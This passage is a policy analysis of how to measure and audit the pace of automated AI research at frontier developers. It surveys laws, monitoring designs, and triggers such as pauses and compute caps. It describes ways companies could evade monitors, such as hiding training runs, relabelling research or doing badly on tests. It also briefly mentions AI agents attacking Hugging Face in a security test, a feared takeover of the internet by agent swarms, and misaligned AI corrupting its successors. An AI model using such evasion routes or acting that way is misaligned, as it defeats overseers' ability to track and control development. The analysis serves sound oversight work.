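Common definitions matter because different units can give different growth rates. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 9.5-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 when measured in electrical power, but 17-fold when measured in H100 equivalents, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. If one company reported power and another reported operations, the second would seem to be growing much faster even if both were buying the same chips.

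Companies should also report data on their safety and capabilities teams separately. AI may speed up safety research less, since success there is harder to measure, and a company-wide average would hide the difference. The set excludes compute's share of spending because that measure is so ambiguous, but an auditor could still use the accounts behind it to check the reported compute.

### Gaming and how to catch it

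Companies have a reason to understate automation if they fear regulation, and to exaggerate it if they want customers or investors. Even accurate figures can mislead if a company leaves others out, as Anthropic did in August with its estimate of its own speed-up.

Loose definitions make the reported data easier to manipulate. A company could list its research agents under a product team, replace employees with contractors, or delay a training run until after the reporting date. Auditors could respond by choosing some reporting dates at random and requiring the company to assign every computing job to a category.

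Even a simple outside check can find errors, as when METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer. An updated review, which accounted for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, raised no further problems with how the company had presented the evidence.

Auditors can't check every record, but they can compare a random sample with the original logs. If a fraction f of the records is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n checks is:

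1 − (1 − f)^n

Bodkin and colleagues use this kind of calculation for a different audit, in which researchers explain their work without help from AI. If 10% of projects would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. They estimate that 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. If only 1% of records were wrong, an auditor would need to check about 230 to have a 90% chance of finding an error.

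A simple random sample would probably miss a single hidden training run. If the run is one of 10,000 jobs, a sample of 22 jobs has a 0.2% chance of including it. But if the run used 20% of the company's compute and the auditor selects jobs in proportion to their compute, 22 selections have a 99% chance of including it.

This works only if the run appears in the logs. To find missing jobs, the auditor would have to compare the logged total with electricity use or bills from cloud providers. Public estimates are too imprecise to reveal missing jobs. OpenAI could leave a quarter of its compute out of a report and the reported total would still fall within Epoch AI's estimated range for the end of 2025.

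Comparing measures can reveal other problems. If a company reports that AI's share of research is flat, but its internal agents use three times as much compute as before and its researchers spend half as much time coding, the auditor should ask why the measures disagree.

### Chinese developers and open-weight models

There is much less evidence about Chinese developers. Epoch AI's estimates of who uses AI chips don't include any, and METR's risk report on AI agents covered only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai are partial exceptions because both went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI found that Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025. Anthropic was spending at about 11 times that rate. Accounts like these show that a developer has less compute, but not how efficiently it uses what it has, and a company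 short of chips has an especially strong reason to look for better software.

Open-weight models fill part of this gap, because anyone can test them and measure their loss. In October, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level that the best closed models were at six to seven months earlier. A shrinking lag could mean that open-weight developers were progressing faster. But a monitor can't tell from the weights how much compute went into a model, whether its developer distilled it from another company's model, or what stronger models the developer has kept to itself.

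Once people can download a model, its developer can't track who uses it for AI research. Bodkin and colleagues note that open-source projects have already run automated research without anyone reviewing the intermediate results, but they consider the leading companies a much larger and more immediate threat, because serious self-improvement requires the best models, large datasets and a lot of compute. Records of chips and data centres may be the only data a monitor has on a group working with downloaded models.

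## How could monitoring be organised across developers?

A few companies hold most of the data a monitor needs, and none of the main American or European rules requires them to report how fast their AI software is improving. Some of these rules come close, because they already require developers to report on the risks of their models, including models they use internally.

### What present rules require

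California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring developers to report the pace of their research. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and financial damage, so a developer can send a complete summary without giving any figure for the pace of its research.

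Efficiency gains may also be weakening the law's compute threshold. By Anthropic's count, most of the models it released in 2026 fall below 10^26 operations. If the law counts compute in the same way, those models don't meet its definition of a frontier model. California's technology department must recommend updates to such definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gap. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

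The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. It also asks each company that signs it to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and to justify the estimate. If a company defined a tier for automated research, the EU's AI Office could learn when it expected to reach that tier.

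These estimates concern levels of risk, not the pace of progress. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think its exemption for research excludes internal testing. Where the Act applies, the European Commission has had strong powers since August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

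In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report their plans for large training runs and computing clusters, the results of safety tests and their security measures. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR called the proposal valuable and expected it to affect only a few organisations, if any. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

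An executive order of June 2026 called instead for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, after the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, so this access could come too late to warn of a fast acceleration.

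The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. It commits them to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by the board, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

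Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Those standards are the next obvious opportunity to require measurements of the pace of AI software progress. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force.

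| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must developers report their pace? | Must they report the use of AI in research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Only where it affects catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act and code | Act in force, code voluntary | No, but signatories forecast when they will reach new risk tiers | Only where it affects a model's systemic risk |
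| June executive order | Voluntary | No | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, standards due in January | Not among its main commitments | Not among its main commitments |

Some members of Congress want to ban recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. In November, according to Reason magazine, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would also depend on measurement. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so a regulator would have to decide how much AI help counts as self-improvement and would need company reports to check compliance.

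### Five ways to organise monitoring

Anyone designing a monitoring system has to decide who collects the figures, who checks them, who may see them, how to fund the system, and how to respond to companies that refuse to cooperate. The table compares five designs, all of which could use the same set of reports.

| Design | Collects | Checks | Sees each company's figures | Pays | If a company refuses |
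|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The company | The company, or a reviewer it chooses | The public, after redactions | The company | Criticism, or a fine if a law requires the report |
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators | The evaluators | The evaluators | Donors, the company or a levy | The evaluators can say so publicly |
| Government body | A public agency | Its inspectors or approved auditors | The agency, which publishes industry totals | Taxpayers or a levy | Fines or a court order |
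| Joint body of developers | Its staff | Its staff or an outside auditor | Its staff, or nobody | Member companies | Loss of membership |
| International body | National agencies | International inspectors | National agencies and inspectors | Governments | Pressure from other governments |

### Reports by the companies

Companies could start publishing measurements immediately, without a new law or institution. The main weakness is that they would choose what to reveal. In August, for example, Anthropic published only that its speed-up was below 2.

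*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' current claims about safety are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that it is more urgent for companies to publish much more evidence. An auditor who only verified such claims would add little. On pace, "our research has not doubled in speed" is a weak claim to audit, but other scientists can criticise a compute-efficiency gain measured at two scales and published with its method.

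Cotra also expects openness to help companies learn from each other, since they find it hard to share details privately. It would bring in outside experts who gain less from rapid progress than company employees do, and make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent.

Trade secrets limit how much a company can publish. California's law handles this reasonably well. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the originals for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. If the same rule applied to measurements of pace, an investigator could later check whether a redacted figure had really been a trade secret. However, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a weak deterrent for a company with billions in revenue.

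### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators with the same access as staff can look for evidence that a company would not think to publish or would not want to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators this access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, quotes the company as encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

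The embedded team's terms are better than earlier ones. Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review published on October 20, although *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing. For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It can't veto the embedded team's findings, and it can require redactions only in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

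Anthropic still decides what belongs in each category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This matters for measuring pace because the company also describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Anthropic could argue that even a growth rate in compute efficiency would reveal an architectural detail. An arbiter employed by neither side could settle such disputes, perhaps with a presumption that ratios can be published but methods cannot.

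Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners have more power, because a bank cannot send them away and their agency can order it to change its behaviour. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

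METR is more independent of AI companies financially than socially. According to its *About* page, it has accepted no money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a lot of free access to their models. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, so it does not need developers' fees. Its conclusion that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold suggests that friendly relations haven't silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement just when the findings matter most.

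Other auditors may be less independent. Under the Accord, each company hires its own, and the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of hiring can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared two groups of auditors. Factories chose and paid the first group. The researchers assigned the second group at random, paid them from a central fund and sometimes rechecked their work. The second group was 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit.

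AI developers could likewise pay a levy into a fund that assigned their evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. Judgements about research speed are also harder to recheck than a pollution reading from a chimney. A second team could more easily recheck measurements such as compute efficiency, by rerunning the calculation from the same logs.

Monitoring would require a modest number of specialists. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at six developers would mean 24 assessments and 660 person-weeks a year, the work of about 14 people who each work 46 weeks. Managers, security staff and people to build the tests would also be needed. It may be harder to find 14 specialists with the right skills and no close ties to a developer than to fund their salaries.

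Evaluators who work at several companies could also leak one company's methods to another. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Outside attackers are also a threat. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses. If evaluators left raw logs on the developer's own computers and took away only the calculated ratios, an attacker would have less to steal from them.

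Evaluators also need common methods to compare companies. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR described a plan to inform the public about loss-of-control risks by assessing each company periodically and combining the results into public reports on the whole industry.

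METR has since tried a version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how METR wrote a private report for each company, and how each company could then approve the non-public evidence that appeared in the joint report. The same procedure would suit measurements of pace, but a company with embarrassing results could withhold its approval or decline to take part next time.

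### Confidential reports to a government

A government can make participation compulsory. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure AI continuously, much as they measure inflation, partly to get early warning of risks. They wanted governments to set the objectives and control the core data, while hiring universities and companies for some of the technical work. Officials would then come to understand the technology, and governments would depend less on outsiders.

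But they said they did not want governments to seek privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Officials would have analysed published research and tested products any customer could buy. This limit was sensible when most leading research was public. A monitor that kept to it now would see only released models and miss the compute records and internal models where an acceleration appears first.

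Later proposals would gather data from inside the companies. In March 2025, METR advised the US government to measure how far leading American developers had automated their research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how compute is divided, and compute's share of research spending. These reports would provide a lot of information about automation but would not show how fast the software is improving. To measure that, a government would also have to collect data on compute efficiency.

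Official statistics are a useful precedent for handling such reports. The US Census Bureau can require businesses to answer its economic surveys, and its staff face prison if they reveal an individual company's answers. The law also forbids the bureau from using the answers for anything except statistics. These rules protect trade secrets and give companies little reason to lie, because an honest answer can't be used against them.

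The precedent fits less well because there are so few leading AI developers. An industry total can reveal a member's figure to a rival that subtracts its own. Statisticians guard against this with a test called the p-percent rule. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest companies' figures, the agency publishes the total only if:

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p / 100) × x₁

Suppose five companies use 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units of compute to run research agents, and p is 15. The left side is 100 − 40 − 30 = 30 and the right side is 6, so the agency can publish the total. The second-largest company learns only that the largest uses at most 70 units, far more than the true 40. If there were only three companies, using 50, 45 and 5 units, the left side would be 5 and the right side 7.5. The agency would withhold the total, because the second-largest company could use it to work out that the largest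 used at most 55 units, which is within 10% of the true 50.

Totals can also hide an acceleration at a single company, so the agency could instead publish how many developers are progressing at more than twice their baseline pace. That would reveal the acceleration without naming the company, although rivals might guess which one it was and speed up in response.

A strict promise to use the data only for statistics would also prevent it from serving as a warning. If one company's rate of software progress tripled, the statisticians would know but could not tell anyone with the power to act. The law would need an exception requiring the agency to inform named officials when a company's figure passed a set threshold. Companies would then have a reason to underreport, so the agency would need to audit their answers to its questionnaires.

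Governments may lack the skill to do this, but they have tested technology on a large scale before. After independent researchers found in 2018 that commercial facial-analysis systems worked less well for some groups of people, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial-recognition systems and published 1,200 pages of analysis. But it had access to the products and could run the same test on each. To judge the pace of research, officials would have to interpret private records that even METR and Anthropic's own researchers found ambiguous.

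*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal from November 2026, would have government agencies set a common scale of AI hazards within six months. Independent examiners embedded in the companies would check the safeguards for each level, as in the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The proposal lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as hazards, but not fast AI research, which the embedded examiners could also measure at little extra cost. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

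### A joint body of developers

Developers could also pool their figures without waiting for a government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that information from other developers about risks can help a company update its safety thresholds, emergency plans and customer checks. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a partial model. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing information about the pace of research would be harder, and Cotra reports that attempts to share evidence privately between AI companies have been very difficult.

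Competition law may limit what AI developers can share with each other. Competitors that exchange plans or sensitive business data may be able to coordinate at their customers' expense, so American and European authorities can treat the exchange itself as illegal. US agencies used to publish conditions under which they would normally not challenge an exchange. An independent party had to run it, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies wrote these conditions for health care, but other industries also relied on them until the agencies withdrew them in 2023.

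The conditions suit early warning poorly, even as a guide to good practice. There may be fewer than five developers at the frontier, and one of them could easily account for more than a quarter of the compute. Waiting three months for the data would use up much of the warning time. Companies that report separately to a government under a law avoid most of the problem, because they are not making an agreement with one another. A clear statutory exemption for safety measurements would also help.

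Cryptography could at least keep the individual figures secret. In secure multi-party computation, companies calculate a total together without showing their own numbers to anyone. Suppose three companies want to add the figures 2, 3 and 7. Each splits its figure into three random parts that sum to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum |
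|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's figure | 10 | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| Company B's figure | −4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Company C's figure | 8 | −9 | 8 | 7 |
| Subtotal announced | 14 | −6 | 4 | 12 |

Each company announces the subtotal of the parts it holds, and the subtotals add up to 12, the correct total. Employers in Boston have used this kind of calculation to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing their payrolls. But the method can't detect a false number, so an auditor would still have to check each figure before the company entered it. A company can also subtract its own figure from the total to learn the sum of the others.

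A joint body funded by its members would also struggle to discipline them. It could expel a company that refused to report, but it would then know even less about that company's progress.

### An international body

No single country can regulate every developer, and a government may hesitate to slow its own companies if it can't see what foreign ones are doing. The closest precedent for shared monitoring between rival states is nuclear safeguards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. Member governments pay for the agency. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't punish anyone itself.

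The inspectors work towards explicit targets. They aim to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, and to do so within a month if the plutonium is in a form that could quickly go into one. An AI monitor needs similar targets for how large a change it must be able to detect and how soon. It might aim to detect a doubling in the pace of software progress within three months of it happening.

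The comparison fails for software itself. Nuclear material is physical, so inspectors can draw up a balance for each site:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

An algorithm has no such balance because copying it leaves the original in place, but compute is a better match. About 300,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed can perform roughly 10^27 operations in three months. If a company's logs show only 8 × 10^26, the missing 2 × 10^26 would be enough to train a model above California's threshold. But the gap disappears if the chips ran at 32%, so inspectors would need to measure how heavily the company used them. Even a perfect balance would reveal only hidden training runs, not whether the recorded runs used much better methods.

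Nuclear safeguards also show the danger of checking only what a government declares. Until 1991, inspectors in Iraq visited declared sites while the state ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency later gained wider access, but only in states that agreed to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

National agencies could first use the same definitions and exchange their results, since a treaty body for AI would probably take years to create. METR already works with both the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, so governments could begin by asking it for comparable measurements.

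### Developers outside the system

Each of these designs will miss some developers. The Accord's six signatories are all American, and Chinese companies have no obvious reason to send their research figures to a US agency. California's law could miss even a domestic developer if it sold nothing and used its AI only for research. Its revenue might be below $500 million, in which case it would not have to report on internal use, however fast it was progressing. Such a company would find it harder to stay below a threshold based on the compute it controls, and cloud providers could help enforce that threshold by reporting customers that rent very large clusters.

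A monitor has to rely on estimates for developers that refuse or can't be reached. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups start with compute and researcher headcount, which leave some public traces. These estimates can show which companies have the resources for a rapid acceleration and deserve closer attention, but not how efficiently they use those resources.

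## What should follow when measurements show acceleration?

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for acceleration, and it continued its research. A measurement slows development only if a company or government has decided beforehand what it will do at a given value. A trigger is a measured or forecast value at which a prior commitment or rule requires a stated response. Without one, managers have to decide in the middle of a race, when they have the most to lose by stopping. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to track and forecast risk from the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. Better measurement improves only the ability to track and forecast risk.

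### Davidson's conditional pause

In the Forethought note, Davidson proposes that a company pause development if either of his two warning signs appears, unless it already has certain protective measures in place. If software progress has sped up but the cause is unclear, the company pauses at least temporarily to find out whether AI is responsible. If a model passes the test of research tasks but seems unlikely to speed up research much, the company may continue, but it must review that decision monthly for six months and set a new test that would trigger a pause.

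Davidson prioritises three protective measures. Security has to keep out both well-resourced states and the company's own best AI, because a state that stole the model might refuse to join a global pause. Alignment, confinement and monitoring together have to guarantee that misaligned AI isn't corrupting its successors. Finally, an outside organisation has to approve major decisions, including any to improve capabilities rapidly. This outside approval would also reassure competitors.

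He is less sure about the rest. The company would work out how fast it could safely improve its AI, then commit to that speed limit. It would also use more than twice as much internal inference compute on alignment as on capabilities, so that most of its AI labour went to safety. This ratio excludes training compute, so a company could meet it and still use most of its compute on capabilities. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute to train and test more capable models and 9 units to run research agents. It could comply by giving alignment 7 of the 9 units, and capabilities would still get 62 of the 69 units.

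The guarantee about misaligned AI could make the pause very long. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

### The exception for a less cautious competitor

Davidson would let a company exceed its speed limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". A similar exception covers the commitment on alignment compute. Neither exception applies to the initial pause or to outside sign-off.

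The exception could still make the speed limit ineffective if each company judged its own case. Two companies could each call the other less cautious and both speed up. The word "demonstrably" helps only if someone else examines the evidence. The outside organisation in Davidson's scheme could do that. It could also limit the company to the speed it needs to keep its position, and withdraw permission once the competitor slows down.

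A company with a lead would not need the exception immediately. If it is six months ahead and progresses at half its competitor's pace, the competitor takes a year to catch up. If it is three months ahead and stops completely, the competitor catches up in three months, or in six weeks if the competitor doubles its pace.

Davidson also allows the company to adopt a new policy with a higher speed limit, whether or not it has a competitor. This is the bigger weakness, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy just when it becomes inconvenient. The limit would be more credible if any increase required outside approval and several months' notice.

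### What the companies' own policies require

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong security controls for a model that reaches the High level for self-improvement, as GPT-6.2 Astra has. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has to say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. This exception is narrower than Davidson's, but OpenAI has since said it will change the framework.

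Google recommends stricter security at each of its levels for automated research. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach those levels. Neither measure limits the pace of research.

Anthropic once promised not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and committed instead to regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it thought both that it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under those terms, meeting the threshold in November did not by itself oblige the company to stop.

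### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's first steps

Anthropic's chief executive had by then argued publicly for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind in September: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a security test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

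He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then adds common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally attempts to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

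In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that would let the government block the training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. The law would also impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security staff may use a new model during the 14 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if its safety work is not far enough along. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until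 it has better safeguards against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

Two groups have estimated how much time these steps would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
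|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining gains only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The delay gains so little because the rest of the research continues.

The waiting period has a modest effect for a similar reason: researchers keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. But it becomes more effective as progress speeds up. If AI's help doubles the pace of research every six months, researchers whose models are two months old work at 79% of the pace they could otherwise reach. If the pace doubles every month, that figure falls to 25%. This supports Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, although 14 days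 is a very short wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the waits would add up to 84 days over six generations of models, and wants Anthropic to stop instead.

### Limits on research compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with them. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute going to this research, so the cap would cut its research compute by about three-quarters.

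How much that slows software progress depends on whether labour can replace compute, which is disputed. Under Cotra's formula, the pace would fall to 48% of its previous level, and a labour uplift of 4.3 would restore it. In the harmonic-mean example, the pace would fall to 38%, and even unlimited labour could raise it only to 47%. The company would also have to run any additional AI labour within the cap.

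A percentage cap allows more research compute as the company's total compute grows. If the total grows fourfold a year, close to OpenAI's rate in 2024 and 2025, 15% of it will equal 64% of the starting total in about a year. The cap would have to keep falling to hold research compute steady.

California may become the first government to try such limits. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on December 7, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) lists the state's attorney general as a joint sponsor. The bill would cap research compute and impose a waiting period, both from April 2027, but it leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. They would also have to report their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and their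 staff's estimates of uplift.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but identify a serious loophole. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Suppose the newest model a developer may use for research is four months old and took 3 × 10^25 operations. A new model trained with just under 10^25 operations would match it if efficiency had tripled in those four months, a rate of 27-fold a year. Anthropic's own example reaches its threshold at the same growth rate. The loophole therefore matters most when progress is fastest, which is also when the state most needs the limits to work.

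The bill might also come too late. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027, but the bill wouldn't require independent checks of the companies' compute reports until October 2028.

### Bans

The limit could be a complete ban. According to Reason magazine, the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. California also has a bill for an outright moratorium, SB 11, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions but does not analyse.

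It is hard to decide which uses of AI Casar's narrower ban on self-improvement should cover. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other extreme, AI would build its own successor without human intervention or understanding. Banning the established uses would stop ordinary engineering, while banning only the extreme case would allow a company to automate almost everything and keep one person to approve the results. A waiting period avoids some of this problem because it restricts when a company may use a model rather than how much of the work the model does.

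### Comparing the limits

| What the rule limits | Example | What it restrains | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Cap on research compute | Training, experiments and research agents | Relabel research, use another company's chips, or get more from each experiment |
| Measured progress | Speed limit, or common limit on pretraining loss | Better models, whatever the cause | Do badly on the test, or save up better methods for later |
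| Degree of automation | Waiting period, or ban on self-improvement | Help from AI in building its successors | Release many small upgrades, use exempt models, or keep a token human in charge |

Limits on inputs work even if nobody can accurately measure software progress, but better software gradually weakens them. Limits on measured progress don't have that weakness, but a company can keep looking for better methods while it waits. Limits on automation act on the feedback that makes an acceleration dangerous, but they would do little to slow an acceleration that came from people and chips.

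*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap on R&D compute with a deployment lag, since the cap slows research at once and the lag has a larger effect later. Both measures need a reliable account of what every chip is doing, because a company could otherwise run forbidden work on unmonitored machines. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that the same is true of nearly all limits on inputs, including delays in internal use. Dean and Larsen's longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) concedes that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but estimates that further checks could keep the error to about 6%.

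Someone also has to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition that includes some harmless work to one that misses actual capabilities research. Such a broad definition makes evasion harder, but it could discourage safety research that also improves models.

Most of these proposals apply whatever the measured pace, but measurements of compute efficiency would still show whether they were working. If a company reported a large cut in research compute and its efficiency kept growing as before, either it was using research compute that the cap didn't count, or compute mattered less to progress than the cap's designers thought.

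A rule can also use a capability score as its trigger, as ptd (2026) suggests in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. From the current record of 174, a company would reach 205 in about 27 months at the earlier trend of 14 points a year, or 13 months at twice that pace. The deadline therefore comes sooner when progress speeds up. But in the AI Futures Project's model, AI can do nearly all white-collar work at about 210 points. At the faster pace, the extra safety work would begin only two months before AI reached that level.

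### The case against slowing down, and the replies

False alarms could make triggers disruptive. In the earlier example, an alarm line two standard deviations above the trend gave a 24% chance of a false alarm within a year. Suppose six developers all had to pause whenever any one of them set off the alarm. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year would be 81%. A line at three standard deviations cuts this to about 9%, but it delays the warning by another two and a half months.

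The best approach is to start with a response that causes little disruption. A first alarm could trigger an audit and a ban of a few weeks on using the newest model for capabilities research. A full pause would follow only if better evidence confirmed the acceleration. This works less well if the acceleration is sudden, because there may be no time for a second step.

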